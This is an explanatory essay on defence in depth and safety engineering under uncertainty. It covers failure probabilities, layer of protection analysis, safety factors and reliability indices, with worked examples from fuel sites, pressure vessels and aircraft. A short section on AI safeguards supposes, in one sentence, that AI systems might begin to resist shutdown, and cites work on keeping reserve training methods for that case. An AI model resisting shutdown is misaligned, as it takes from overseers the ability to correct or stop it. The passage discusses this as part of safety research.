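# Combining protective layers when their reliability is poorly known

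## Protective layers and the numbers they rest on

Defence in depth means guarding against a serious accident with several safeguards, so that one failure does not by itself lead to harm. Writing about the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public*, Drouin traces the idea to the trench warfare of the First World War. Engineers applied it to nuclear reactors in the 1950s, and designers of chemical plants and particle accelerators now take much the same approach. Drouin wants layers because engineers cannot foresee every accident and may misjudge the effects of those they do foresee.

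Engineers calculate how much safety the layers add from failure rates that they often have to guess. Suppose that each of two safeguards fails one time in ten. Together they stop 99 dangerous events out of 100, provided that the second is no more likely to fail when the first has failed and that the one-in-ten figure is right. If the two always fail on the same occasions, the pair stops 90 events in 100, no more than either would alone. If they fail independently but each actually fails one time in five, the pair stops 96, and four times as many dangerous events get through as the designer expected.

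### The basic terms

A *protective layer* is a device, rule, check or action meant to stop an *initiating event* from causing harm. For example, a bath tap left running is an initiating event, and the harm is water coming through the ceiling of the flat below. The overflow hole below the rim of the bath is one protective layer, and a drain in the floor is another.

In 2005 petrol overflowed from a storage tank at Buncefield, a British fuel terminal, and the vapour exploded. In response, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, issued guidance. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) requires every protective layer to have a way to detect the danger, decide what to do and act in time. An alarm that rings when a tank is nearly full therefore does not count as a layer unless someone can hear it and shut off the flow.

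The *probability of failure on demand*, written *p*, is the chance that a layer does not work when it is needed. If hair blocks the overflow hole one in ten times that water reaches it, the hole has *p* = 0.1. Initiating events have a yearly frequency instead. For example, the tenants might forget to turn off the tap twice a year.

The *target frequency* is the highest yearly frequency of the harmful event that the responsible body accepts. The landlord might accept one flooded ceiling in a hundred years, or 0.01 a year. The landlord chooses this number, whereas *p* and the frequency of forgotten taps are estimates that may be wrong. Regulators make similar decisions for industry. Under one British criterion, repeated in Health and Safety Executive guidance, a single accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 a year.

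*Redundant layers* all act on the same event, so harm follows only if all of them fail. The overflow hole and the floor drain are redundant. *Alternate layers* could each do the job, but only one is in use at a time, either because someone chose it or because the usual one is unavailable. A bather who wants a reminder can set the kitchen timer, or her phone if the timer's battery is flat. If she sets the phone and it fails, the timer will not go off, so the *p* that matters is the phone's.

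### Multiplying failure probabilities

Count a thousand forgotten taps. Hair has blocked the overflow hole on 100 of those occasions. If the state of the floor drain has nothing to do with the state of the hole, and its own *p* is also 0.1, the drain fails on 10 of the 100, and the ceiling gets wet 10 times in 1,000. For any number of independent layers the same reasoning gives the product rule:

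P(every layer fails) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The chance that two layers both fail is always the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails *given that the first has failed*. If the layers are independent, the second number is the second layer's ordinary *p*. With two forgotten taps a year, the rule gives 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02 floods a year, or one flood in fifty years. That is twice the rate the landlord accepts, and the true rate is probably higher, because hair from the same bathroom can clog both drains.

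The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives an industrial example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. The chance that all three fail is higher than the one in a billion that independence would imply, because one fire can destroy them all. Reactor designers try to make independence a fair assumption. Drouin describes how they give redundant pumps separate pipes and compartments, and drive some pumps with motors and others with steam.

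Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, applies layer of protection analysis to a petrol tank like those at Buncefield. One initiating event in his example is an operator opening the valves to the wrong tank. He assumes this happens once in 200 fills, and the site fills tanks 50 times a year, so he expects 0.25 errors a year. Three layers can stop the error from causing an overflow: an alarm with a control-room operator who responds to it, a level check by a second operator, and an automatic trip. Each gets a *p* of 0.1, so the wrong-tank error should cause 0.25 × 0.001 = 0.00025 overflows a year, or one in 4,000 years. An overflow leads to the explosion only if the weather is calm (probability 0.03) and something then ignites the vapour cloud (0.8), so the explosion frequency is 6 in a million a year. Chambers's target is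 1 in 10 million a year, sixty times lower, because such an explosion could kill people outside the site.

An explosion frequency of one in 10 million a year is too low to check by observing a tank. Engineers calculate it by multiplying estimates, so errors in the estimates compound. If each of the three layers actually failed one time in five, the explosion would be eight times as frequent as calculated. Chambers took his inputs from the kind of assessment he had reviewed for some twenty years, and he warns that neither he nor the Health and Safety Executive endorses them for use anywhere else.

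### Variability and error

The claim that a bracket holds 100 kilograms can be wrong about a particular bracket for two reasons. One is *variability*, the real difference from case to case. Brackets from one production line differ in strength because the metal and the manufacture are never exactly the same, and more knowledge does not remove these differences. The other is *error*, the unknown gap between an estimate and the true value. The engineer may have calculated an average strength of 100 kilograms when the true average is 94. Tests and better models can reduce this gap.

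Acar, An and colleagues, in *Options for Using test data to update failure stress*, separate the two for structural parts of aircraft. If C is the calculated average strength, their model amounts to this:

true average = C × (1 + e)

strength of one piece = C × (1 + e) × (1 + v)

The error *e* is unknown but the same for every piece, while the variability *v* differs from piece to piece. The technical literature also calls the error epistemic uncertainty and the variability aleatory uncertainty. With unlimited tests, the average result would equal the true average, and the engineer could determine *e* exactly.

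Even a few tests help. In one example from Acar and colleagues, scaled so that the calculated strength is 100, the engineer assumes that the true average is within 10 of her calculation and that no piece differs from that average by more than 15. Three pieces break at 105, 110 and 115. Because one piece held until 115, the true average must be at least 100, so the possible range shrinks from 90–110 to 100–110. The tests halve the range of possible error but don't reduce the scatter between pieces, so the next piece made may still be 15 weaker than the average.

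The difference starts to matter when there are two layers. Suppose a shelf hangs from two brackets, either of which could carry it alone. If strength varies independently from bracket to bracket, a weak left bracket is no sign of a weak right one, and the engineer can multiply their probabilities of breaking to get the chance that both break. But if she has overestimated the average strength, both brackets are weaker than she believes, and the chance that both break is higher than she calculated.

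Failure probabilities and loads are open to the same kind of error. The Health and Safety Executive warns that manufacturers may have measured a component's performance in idealised conditions, and that the component may do considerably worse on a real site. A load was misjudged at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, where an electrical fault on 19 September 2008 released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. According to Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, the helium flow was well above the "maximum credible incident" in an earlier risk analysis, and engineers afterwards revised both the scenario and the protection.

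### Risk and uncertainty

Decision theorists divide lack of knowledge differently, into *risk* and *uncertainty*. In Hansson's examples in *Safe Design* (2006), a roulette player decides under risk because she knows the probability of every outcome. Someone choosing between two dinner parties decides under uncertainty, since she does not know the probabilities, or not precisely enough, and may not even know what the possible outcomes are. This sense of "risk" is much narrower than the everyday one, which covers almost any danger.

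By this definition, hardly any engineering decision is a decision under risk. Hansson points out that even when a failure rate is based on long experience, there is some doubt about whether the estimate is correct, and more about whether it applies in the new setting. He thinks no meaningful probability is available for some hazards, such as how people will behave around a new design. For example, drivers with better brakes have driven faster or braked later.

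An engineer who calculates with *p* = 0.1 has chosen to treat an uncertain probability as known. This is often a useful simplification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treating a failure frequency as known is safer for a component with a long, well-documented record than for a new type of component, for which experts' estimates need continual updating.

The two distinctions only partly match. Well-documented scatter between brackets comes close to risk in Hansson's sense. Error usually belongs with uncertainty, but Acar and colleagues give it a probability distribution so that they can calculate with it, treating every value between two bounds as equally likely. The result is reliable only if the bounds are.

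Hansson uses the distinction to explain why engineers add layers that their own calculations do not require. Sweden plans to put its nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them in deep rock. He writes that the whole series of layers would not be necessary by the usual standards of probabilistic analysis. But if a canister fails for a reason nobody included in the calculation, the clay may still hold the waste.

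### A fixed factor or a calculated probability

Engineers have two main ways of designing with uncertain numbers. One is the *safety factor*, a fixed ratio of the load a structure can bear to the load its designers expect. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Probabilistic Design* gives it as FS = R/S, where R is the resistance and S the load. In Hansson's example, a bridge with a factor of 2 is calculated to resist twice the greatest load it will meet in practice.

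The other way is to calculate a failure probability. The engineer describes the possible values of R and S with probability distributions and works out how likely the load is to exceed the resistance. She then compares the result with the highest failure probability that the responsible body accepts.

### Safeguards on AI systems

Developers of AI systems also stack safeguards, and the same doubts apply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contains the complaint that everyone recommends layers for these systems and "nobody says what a layer is worth". The argument for layers again relies on the product rule, where *p* is now the chance that a layer misses an attack.

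Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten techniques for keeping an AI system safe, each with a failure probability of 0.1. If the techniques fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion. If they always fail together, it is one in ten. Dung and Mai concede that where real techniques fall between those figures is inherently uncertain, because it depends on how the techniques would behave in new circumstances. The 0.1 is also only an illustration. If each technique had a failure probability of 0.2 and they failed independently, the chance that all ten fail would be about one in 10 million, roughly a thousand times higher.

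Dung and Mai also want developers to keep some methods in reserve, such as another training method to switch to if AI systems begin to resist shutdown. These are alternate layers, so multiplying their failure probabilities by those of the safeguards already running would overstate the protection.

Developers also have to estimate how dangerous a model is. They choose its safeguards partly from a *capability estimate*, a measured or judged value for what the model can do. If that estimate is too low, they deploy the model with safeguards meant for a weaker one.

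## Listing the layers and giving each a fixed credit

Chambers's petrol tank calculation is an example of *layer of protection analysis* (LOPA). Several chemical companies developed the method separately in the 1990s, and an industry committee published a textbook on it in 2001. The analyst gives each safeguard a *credit* rather than modelling it in detail. The credit is a rounded probability of failure on demand, often taken from a published table.

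William Bridges and Arthur Dowell were the textbook's principal authors. In *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) say that probably several million analyses have been done so far. They think that LOPA has greatly benefited industry and that many of its users break its rules.

### One cause and one consequence

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) breaks the method into steps. The analyst picks one harmful consequence and one cause that could lead to it, estimates how often the cause occurs, identifies the layers between the cause and the consequence, and gives each layer a credit. She then multiplies the cause's frequency by the credits and compares the result with the target frequency.

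In one example, a steel vessel holds gas under pressure. A control system reads a pressure sensor and adjusts a valve to keep the pressure steady. The cause is a control system failure that lets the pressure climb, and the consequence is that the vessel bursts.

Even the choice of consequence takes judgement. Some teams assume a catastrophe once the pressure exceeds the level at which the relief valve should open. Bridges and colleagues object that vessels pass a test at 130 or 150 per cent of that pressure, and they would not expect a rupture below about three times the vessel's rated pressure. Analysts can also underestimate the consequence. Before Buncefield, most would have expected overflowing petrol to burn in a pool beside the tank, because engineers believed that petrol did not easily explode. Bridges and colleagues now consider some layers necessary that those analysts would have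 dismissed as overkill.

The analyst next estimates how often the cause occurs. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, an analyst may not claim that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, convert this to 0.0876 failures a year, or about one in eleven years. For the vessel, we can round this to 0.1 a year.

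Three layers stand between the control failure and a burst vessel:

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Control system fails and pressure climbs | 0.1 a year |
| Alarm sounds but the operator does not stop the rise | 0.1 |
| Automatic shutdown fails | 0.01 |
| Relief valve fails to release the gas | 0.01 |
| Vessel bursts | 0.000001 a year |

The result is one burst in a million years. If the company's target is one in 100,000 years, the vessel meets it by a factor of ten.

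These credits are typical of the industry. Foord, Gulland and colleagues (2004), in *Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety*, allow an alarm with an operator to cut the frequency by at most a factor of ten, and say that relief valves usually reduce it by a factor of 100 or more. For automatic shutdowns, engineers use the standard's four *safety integrity levels*, each covering a tenfold range. Level 1 runs from *p* = 0.1 down to 0.01, and level 2 from 0.01 to 0.001. The vessel's shutdown is on the boundary between them. If its designers had not followed the standard at all, the Health and Safety Executive would allow a credit of 0.1 at best, and the vessel would only just meet its target.

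### Which layers count

The Health and Safety Executive sets three tests for a layer. It must be able to prevent the harm on its own, it must be independent of the initiating event and of every other layer, and someone must be able to check that it still works.

The vessel's alarm passes the first test only if the operator has time to act. Foord and colleagues gave alarms no credit on a gas compressor because the pressure would rise too fast for anyone to respond. Chambers and Pearson reviewed analyses that British fuel sites submitted after Buncefield. In many of them, the site had listed an alarm without saying how anyone would respond to it or stop the flow of fuel.

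Independence is harder to judge. Suppose the vessel's alarm and control system share a sensor. If the sensor sticks at a normal value, the control system lets the pressure rise and the alarm doesn't sound. Chambers and Pearson found real submissions in which sites had wrongly claimed credit for a tank gauge's alarm when the initiating event was the failure of that same gauge.

The simplest remedy is to give such an alarm no credit, which means entering its *p* as 1. The vessel's result then rises from one in a million years to one in 100,000, exactly on the target. This is deliberately harsh, because the sensor is not to blame for every control failure. In an illustrative control system from Chambers and Pearson, the sensor accounts for 35 per cent of dangerous failures, and the computer and the valve for the rest. With those proportions, the shared alarm would be useless in 35 per cent of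 cases and would fail one time in ten in the other 65 per cent:

0.35 + 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.415

The alarm would still reduce the risk somewhat, but far less than a credit of 0.1 implies. If analysts examine in detail how each component can fail, the Health and Safety Executive lets them claim some credit for partly shared equipment, but no better than 0.1.

People can also make layers dependent on each other. One fuel site had a second operator check the first operator's reading of the tank level. The site's analysts assumed that each would make a mistake once in 1,000 times, multiplied the two rates, and claimed one error in a million. Chambers and Pearson rejected the multiplication because two people who work together on the same site are likely to make related mistakes. They also doubted the rate assumed for each operator, because specialists at the Health and Safety Executive regard one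 error in 1,000 as very low for an operator. Bridges and colleagues allow an analyst to count any one work group, such as an operating shift, only once for each cause and consequence.

The same paper warns against counting one layer as two. A shutdown system may have two sensors and two valves connected to one computer, with only one sensor and one valve needed for a shutdown. Some organisations treat this as two separate systems and multiply their failure probabilities. This gives a lower combined probability, but a computer fault can still disable both.

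To apply the third test, the Health and Safety Executive wants analysts to ask how a layer's performance could degrade, what to check, and how often. A site can test a sensor by exposing it to the condition it should detect, and an operator's response by running a drill. But according to Bridges and colleagues, most companies have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms. A site without one has not checked the credit of 0.1 it gives the vessel's alarm.

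### Where a layer begins and ends

A layer's credit has to cover everything the layer needs to work. The pipe on either side of a relief valve often has a block valve, which workers close to isolate the relief valve for maintenance. If someone leaves a block valve closed, the gas cannot escape, however reliable the relief valve is.

Bridges and colleagues report data that several companies shared during the writing of a later guidebook. The relief valves themselves failed between 0.1 and 2 per cent of the time. Workers had left a block valve closed between 1 and 4 per cent of the time, despite a tag saying it was sealed open. The guidebook's committee therefore set the credit for a relief valve with ordinary block valves at 0.1. A site can claim more credit if independent audits show that workers leave the valves closed less than 0.5 per cent of the time, or if it installs something more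 reliable than a tag, such as sensors that prevent the plant from starting until both block valves are open.

If the vessel has block valves with tags, its relief valve earns 0.1 and not 0.01, which by itself brings the result to one in 100,000 years. If the alarm also shares the control system's sensor, the calculation becomes:

0.1 × 1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 a year

That is one burst in 10,000 years, ten times the target, on a vessel with the same three safeguards as before.

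### A standby that has to be switched on

The vessel's three layers are redundant. A standby is an alternate layer, so the analyst also has to include the chance that nothing switches it on.

Suppose the site buys a second automatic shutdown system, which takes over when a monitor detects that the main one has failed. Each system has *p* = 0.01, and the switch-over fails 5 times in 100. Now count 10,000 occasions on which the vessel needs a shutdown. The main system fails on 100 of them. On 5 of those the switch-over fails too, so the standby never starts. On the other 95 the standby takes over, and it fails about once. That leaves about 6 occasions in 10,000 with no shutdown:

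P(no shutdown) = 0.01 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.000595

Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 gives 0.0001, about a sixth of the total of about 0.0006, because it leaves out the switch-over, which causes most of the failures. A perfect standby would reduce the total only to about 0.0005, while halving the switch-over's failure rate would reduce it to about 0.00035.

The analyst should therefore treat the two shutdown systems as one layer, with a credit of 0.001 after rounding. Bridges and colleagues say LOPA cannot be used on layers that are not independent. The analyst first has to work out the layers' combined probability of failure, for example with a *fault tree*, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause the whole system to fail.

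Foord and colleagues describe a real pipeline that needed an isolation system with a *p* of 0.0026 or lower to cut off the fuel to a fire. One valve could not achieve this, but they judged that adding a separate manual valve as a backup would make it possible. The switch-over then depends on a person, who has to notice that the first valve has not closed and operate the second.

### Why the credits are powers of ten

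Bridges and colleagues illustrate the rounding with a component whose measured *p* ranges from 0.001 to 0.1, with a mean of 0.008. Writing 0.008 would suggest that engineers know the value to within about 0.001, when it may be wrong by a factor of ten. Bridges and colleagues prefer to write 10⁻²±¹, which means 0.01, give or take a factor of ten.

Rounding also makes the arithmetic simple. The vessel's four inputs are 10⁻¹, 10⁻¹, 10⁻² and 10⁻², so the analyst can multiply them by adding the exponents, which gives 10⁻⁶. Bridges and colleagues see no need for special software. They would rather analysts spent the time writing down the reasons for each layer's credit and how the site maintains that layer.

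But rounding can hide a large error. A *p* of 0.3 is closer to 0.1 than to 1 on a scale of powers of ten, and 0.03 is closer to 0.01 than to 0.1. Suppose the vessel's alarm really fails 30 per cent of the time, and the shutdown and the relief valve 3 per cent each. Every credit in the table is then correctly rounded, yet the true frequency is:

0.1 × 0.3 × 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.000027 a year

That is 27 times the calculated figure and nearly three times the target. Bridges and colleagues do not expect the rounding errors to cancel. The same managers and maintenance staff look after all the layers, so the credits on a badly run site will probably all be too optimistic.

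A credit can also change even when the equipment doesn't. The 2001 textbook gave 0.001 as its example value for a relief valve, but the guidebook's committee later concluded from industry data that 0.01 was more likely. With the older value, the estimate for the vessel would have been one burst in ten million years.

### Adding up the causes

So far the vessel has had one cause of overpressure. Most accidents have several possible causes, and each adds to the total. Chambers shows what happens if an analyst ignores this. The operator who opens the valves to the wrong tank is one of five initiating events in his example:

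| Cause of the overflow | Explosions per million years |
|---|---|
| Level gauge sticks or reads low | 3.3 |
| Operator opens valves to the wrong tank | 6.0 |
| Someone miscalculates the free space in the tank | 6.0 |
| Ship pumps too much fuel | 6.0 |
| Tank's inlet valve fails open | 0.7 |
| All five | 21.9 |

A stuck gauge also disables its alarm, so Chambers gives the alarm no credit in that row. He does the same for the inlet valve.

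The target is 0.1 explosions per million years, so the tank needs another layer. An analyst who looks only at the worst cause divides 0.1 by 6.0 and asks for a layer with *p* = 0.0167, which is safety integrity level 1. Chambers divides 0.1 by the total of 21.9 and gets 0.00456, which is level 2. If the company installed the weaker layer, each cause would meet the target on its own, but explosions would be 3.7 times as frequent as the target allows.

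Chambers attributes the mistake partly to how analysts receive their work. A team that searches for hazards records them line by line, and an analyst may take one line without looking for others that lead to the same accident. LOPA's original format, with one cause and one consequence to a sheet, makes this easy. Chambers accepts that using only the worst cause sometimes gives nearly the right answer, but the analyst has to calculate the total to find out.

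The vessel's one cause uses a tenth of the target, so the vessel could have ten such causes without exceeding it.

### Misuse after thirty years

Bridges and Dowell's most serious complaint is that analysts take credits from a list without checking that they suit the actual equipment. A relief valve in clean gas, for example, is much more reliable than one exposed to acid. They also find sites that claim better values than the published ones after only twenty years of operation and leave out failures that staff corrected before any harm occurred.

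Another complaint is about the probabilities that analysts insert between the cause and the harm, such as the chance that escaping gas ignites or that anyone is nearby. When the result is above the target, some analysts add more of these factors to lower it, which Bridges and colleagues call "cooking" the numbers. An analyst may assume, for instance, that an area is usually empty, even though equipment trouble brings people there. In one incident, the operators, mechanics, engineers and foremen of two shifts were all present because the problem arose during a shift change.

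Such factors may also depend on the cause. Suppose the electric heating on a water pipe loses power once a year, and the weather in Houston is cold enough to freeze the pipe about one week in 52. Multiplying the two gives 0.02 frozen pipes a year. But freezing weather causes some power failures, and if it caused all of them, the pipe would freeze once a year.

Bridges and colleagues advise analysts to leave these factors out wherever possible. Chambers is more permissive and multiplies the frequency of gauge and valve failures by 0.137, the fraction of the year the site spends filling the tank. Without that factor, his total would roughly double, to 47 explosions per million years. He allows the factor only if the equipment has no hidden fault when filling begins, and AIChE guidance has a similar condition. Bridges and colleagues also accept the factor under that condition, but say analysts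 almost always use it incorrectly.

They also think that companies use LOPA far too often. The originators expected analysts to need it for 1 to 10 per cent of the accident scenarios found in a hazard study, but some clients now demand it for all of them. This takes time away from looking for hazards that nobody has listed. Consistent with this, Foord and colleagues found that 281 of the 300 safety functions they assessed on a typical offshore gas platform needed no safety integrity level. For large new plants, they recommend screening with a quicker method first and using LOPA only for the functions that appear to need level 2 or higher.

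The last complaint applies directly to the vessel. Bridges and colleagues call any calculated frequency below one in 10,000 years "meaningless", because no industry has enough experience to check it. Their evidence comes from nuclear power, where they write that reactor operators had to calculate a meltdown frequency of one in a million years per reactor to get a licence. The world's reactors have since run for about 9,000 reactor-years, with eight meltdowns by their count, or roughly one per 1,000 reactor-years. The comparison is crude because it pools every design in every country and includes three meltdowns that they say were never published, for which they cite no source. But the five published meltdowns alone give a rate more than 500 times the calculated figure.

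They infer from this that chemical engineers are probably wrong by a factor of 100 when they calculate a frequency of one in 10,000 years, though they admit they cannot prove it. They still recommend stating results to within a factor of ten, which is hard to reconcile with an error that large.

If they are right, nobody can show that the vessel bursts less than once in 100,000 years, let alone that it meets Chambers's target of one in ten million. But they point out that most companies set their targets by applying LOPA or a similar method to plants that experts already considered well protected. Meeting the target may therefore mean only that the vessel has about as much protection as those plants. Bridges and colleagues advise engineers to distrust the frequencies but trust comparisons between ways of reducing the risk. For example, on the vessel with the shared sensor and the tagged block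 valves, giving the alarm its own sensor would earn the same tenfold credit as fitting the block valves with sensors that prevent an unsafe start, whatever the true frequency of bursts.

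## Safety factors and calculated failure probabilities

The steel vessel in the LOPA example is much stronger than normal operation requires, so it might survive even if the alarm, the shutdown and the relief valve all failed. Its designers had to decide how much spare strength was enough, either by applying a fixed safety factor or by calculating how likely the vessel was to burst.

### The aircraft factor of 1.5

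US rules require an airliner's wing to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load its designers expect in service, unless another rule specifies otherwise (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, calls the greatest expected load the *limit load* and that load multiplied by the safety factor the *ultimate load*. If the worst expected gust would put 100 tonnes on a wing, the wing must withstand 150 tonnes. The wording of the regulation, *Factor of safety*, dates from 1970 and was still in force in February 2026.

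The factor of 1.5 is older, and Zipay, Modlin and Larsen trace it to American military aircraft in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*. In the 1920s designers used a nominal factor of 2, and design loads varied by aircraft type. The US Air Corps adopted 1.5 in 1930, at first only for tails, and formally required it in 1934. A single factor let the Air Corps hold every type to the same standard, and aircraft with about this much spare strength were already flying safely.

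Zipay and colleagues conclude that the safety factor of 1.5 has no single origin and grew out of experience. Some engineers believe it came from the properties of aluminium, because one common alloy breaks at about 1.5 times the stress at which it starts to bend permanently. Zipay and colleagues reject this because the Air Corps had chosen the factor for tails before it began using that alloy, and for other materials of the period the ratio ranged from 1.25 to 1.85.

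Experience with a safety factor is a good reason to keep it, but only for structures similar to those already built with it. Early in the Space Shuttle programme, engineers agreed that modifications to Air Force payloads did not need testing if calculations showed a factor of 2. The original payloads had already passed tests to their ultimate loads. Engineers on other projects later used the same factor to justify not testing a structure at all. Zipay and colleagues call this unacceptable because a high factor cannot make up for a wrong calculation of how the load travels through a structure.

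Spacecraft have a lower factor of 1.4, which also began as a special case. Air Force engineers chose it for the booster of one planned spaceplane and combined it with a separate factor of 1.1 against permanent bending. NASA programmes later accepted the 1.4 without the 1.1. To compensate for the smaller margin, they made overloads less likely, for example by updating the ascent control software on the day of launch and restricting how the craft flies during re-entry.

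### Dividing an animal dose

Toxicologists cannot ethically experiment on people to find the dose at which a chemical harms them, so they divide the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals by safety factors. Clausen and Cantwell list the usual factors in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*. A common one is 10, because humans may be more sensitive than the animals. Another factor of 10 protects people who are more sensitive than most, such as pregnant women. If the highest dose without observed harm in rats is 4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, these two factors give a human limit of 0.04 milligrams per kilogram.

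Toxicologists divide again if the animal study was short or the data are incomplete, and they may divide once more based on expert judgement. Clausen and Cantwell point out that these factors may have to grow as knowledge improves, because a new study could show that humans are far more than ten times as sensitive as rats.

They also give an invented example in which the rule permits too high a dose. A study suggests that the highest dose that does not blind rats is between 2 and 7.3 milligrams per kilogram. Other research suggests that humans are between 0.22 and 13 times as sensitive as rats. Together, these ranges imply that the highest harmless dose for humans could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 33. But the rule divides the study's single result of 4 by 10 to allow for the difference between species, and treats any dose below 0.4 as safe. The data do not support that conclusion, because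 0.4 is more than twice the lower end of the range. The second divisor of 10 would lower the limit to 0.04, but toxicologists include it to protect unusually sensitive people, who would lose that protection if the divisor were needed to correct an error in the estimate from rats.

Such a rule also contains a judgement about values. Toxicologists usually describe the resulting dose as "unlikely" to put people at "appreciable" risk, and no experiment can determine what counts as appreciable. The factors in building codes can include a similar judgement, and may depend on the extent to which people will be in or around the structure.

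### What a factor guards against

Engineers disagree about what the spare strength is for. *Interrelation Between Safety Factors and Reliability* (Elishakoff, 2001) collects explanations from textbooks. According to one, a safety factor allows for uncertain loads, variation in materials, inaccurate geometry and theory, and the serious consequences of some failures. According to another, "factor of ignorance" might be a better name. Elishakoff suspects that the factor is also a kind of personal insurance for design companies.

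Zipay and colleagues give a much shorter list of what the factor covers in aircraft and spacecraft. It includes accidental loads above the limit load, the extra bending that such loads cause, and parts slightly thinner than the analyst assumed but still within tolerance. They say the factor does not cover mistakes in the analysis, bad design, variation in materials or manufacturing errors. Engineers must handle each of these separately. For instance, they take an alloy's strength from statistical tests before applying the factor.

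The two lists are easier to reconcile if we separate what spare strength can do from what an engineer may rely on it to do. A part with spare strength may survive a hole drilled in the wrong place, but Zipay and colleagues would call that luck. An engineer who relied on the 50 per cent margin to cover bad drilling would have less of it left for a violent gust.

A safety factor can protect against events that nobody listed. In 1985 an engine failed on a China Airlines Boeing 747 over the Pacific, and the crew became disoriented in cloud. The aircraft fell 30,000 feet in less than two and a half minutes, and those on board felt forces of up to 5g before the captain regained control. The aircraft's spare strength was useful whether or not its designers had foreseen this series of mistakes, whereas a calculated failure probability would have included the dive only if someone had thought of it.

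The protection is limited, however. In 1966 a Boeing 707 broke up in the air over Japan in turbulence that, according to a report Zipay and colleagues quote, loaded it well beyond the design limit. A factor of 1.5 does not measure how often such a gust will occur, so an engineer needs a probability for that.

### Calculating the probability of failure

Suppose the heaviest load placed on a shelf bracket during its life is 100 kilograms on average, and brackets of this type can hold 150 kilograms on average. The safety factor, calculated from these averages, is 1.5. An individual bracket fails if its heaviest load S exceeds its strength R.

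Suppose also that both quantities follow a *normal distribution*, or bell curve. The *standard deviation*, σ, measures the curve's width. About two thirds of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean, μ. If R and S are independent, we can find the failure probability in three steps.

The first step is to take the difference between strength and load, G = R − S. The bracket fails if G is below zero. The mean of G here is 50 kilograms, the mean strength minus the mean load.

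The second step is to find how widely G varies. Variation in either quantity makes G vary more. If the two quantities are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add, so the standard deviation of G is √(σ_R² + σ_S²). The standard deviations themselves do not simply add, because a high load sometimes falls on a strong bracket.

Third, divide the mean of G by its standard deviation. The result is the *reliability index*, the number of standard deviations between the expected state and failure:

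β = (μ_R − μ_S) / √(σ_R² + σ_S²)

The difference between two independent normal quantities is also normal, so the probability that G falls below zero is Φ(−β), the share of a bell curve that lies more than β standard deviations below its mean. Duke University's *Limit State, Reliability Index, and Safety Factors* (2026) gives a failure probability of one in ten for β = 1.28, one in 1,000 for β = 3.09 and one in a million for β = 4.75.

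If the load and the strength each have a standard deviation of 10 kilograms, then β = 50/√200 = 3.54, and about 2 brackets in 10,000 fail. If both standard deviations are 15 kilograms, β is 2.36 and about 9 brackets in 1,000 fail. If the load has a standard deviation of 20 kilograms and the strength 25, β is 1.56 and about 6 brackets in 100 fail. The safety factor is 1.5 in all three cases, but a bracket in the third case is nearly 300 times as likely to fail as one in the first.

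The failure probability for a given safety factor also depends on which load the factor multiplies. The bracket's factor uses the average load, whereas the aircraft rule uses the limit load, which is already an extreme. If an engineer set the bracket's limit load three standard deviations above the mean, it would be 130 kilograms in the first case. A factor of 1.5 would then require a strength of 195 kilograms, and β would be 6.7 with the same scatter.

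Zipay and colleagues use a simplified version of this calculation to show the effect of lowering the aircraft safety factor from 1.5 to 1.4. They treat the strength as exactly known and the loads as normally distributed. If the limit load is three standard deviations above a mean of zero, a factor of 1.5 puts the breaking point at 4.5 standard deviations, which a load exceeds about 3 times in a million. A factor of 1.4 puts it at 4.2, which a load exceeds about 13 times in a million. They estimate that the change would make an aircraft's structure 4 per cent lighter. They warn that many other things affect reliability, so the probabilities are only a guide to how sensitive reliability is to the factor.

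### The shape of the distribution

The bracket calculation assumed normal distributions (bell curves), but real loads and strengths may not follow them. A normal distribution gives a small probability to a negative strength, which is impossible. Engineers often use a *lognormal distribution* instead, in which the logarithm of the quantity is normally distributed. A lognormal quantity is always positive and has a longer tail on the high side.

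The method stays the same, except that the engineer compares logarithms:

β = (μ_lnR − μ_lnS) / √(σ_lnR² + σ_lnS²)

She can calculate the mean and variance of each quantity's logarithm from the quantity's own mean, μ, and standard deviation. If V is the standard deviation divided by μ, the logarithm has variance ln(1 + V²) and mean ln(μ) minus half that variance. For the first bracket, V is 0.1 for the load and 0.067 for the strength. The means of the logarithms differ by 0.408, and the square root of the sum of their variances is 0.120, so β is 3.40 instead of 3.54.

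| Standard deviations of load and strength | Failure probability, normal | Failure probability, lognormal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0.00020 | 0.00033 | up about 60% |
| 15 and 15 | 0.0092 | 0.0109 | up 18% |
| 20 and 25 | 0.059 | 0.055 | down 6% |

The assumed shape of the distribution matters most where failure is rarest, because the two distributions are almost the same near the middle and differ in the tails. A bracket that fails 6 times in 100 fails under fairly ordinary loads, but one that fails twice in 10,000 fails only with an unusually heavy load, unusually weak metal, or some combination of the two. The two distributions give different probabilities for these extremes. In the last row the differences nearly cancel, because the lognormal distribution makes very heavy loads more likely but very weak brackets less likely.

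The two estimates differ by a larger factor as the bracket gets safer. If the mean strength rises to 170 kilograms and both standard deviations stay at 10, the failure probability is about 4 in 10 million with normal distributions and 2 in a million with lognormal ones, more than five times as high.

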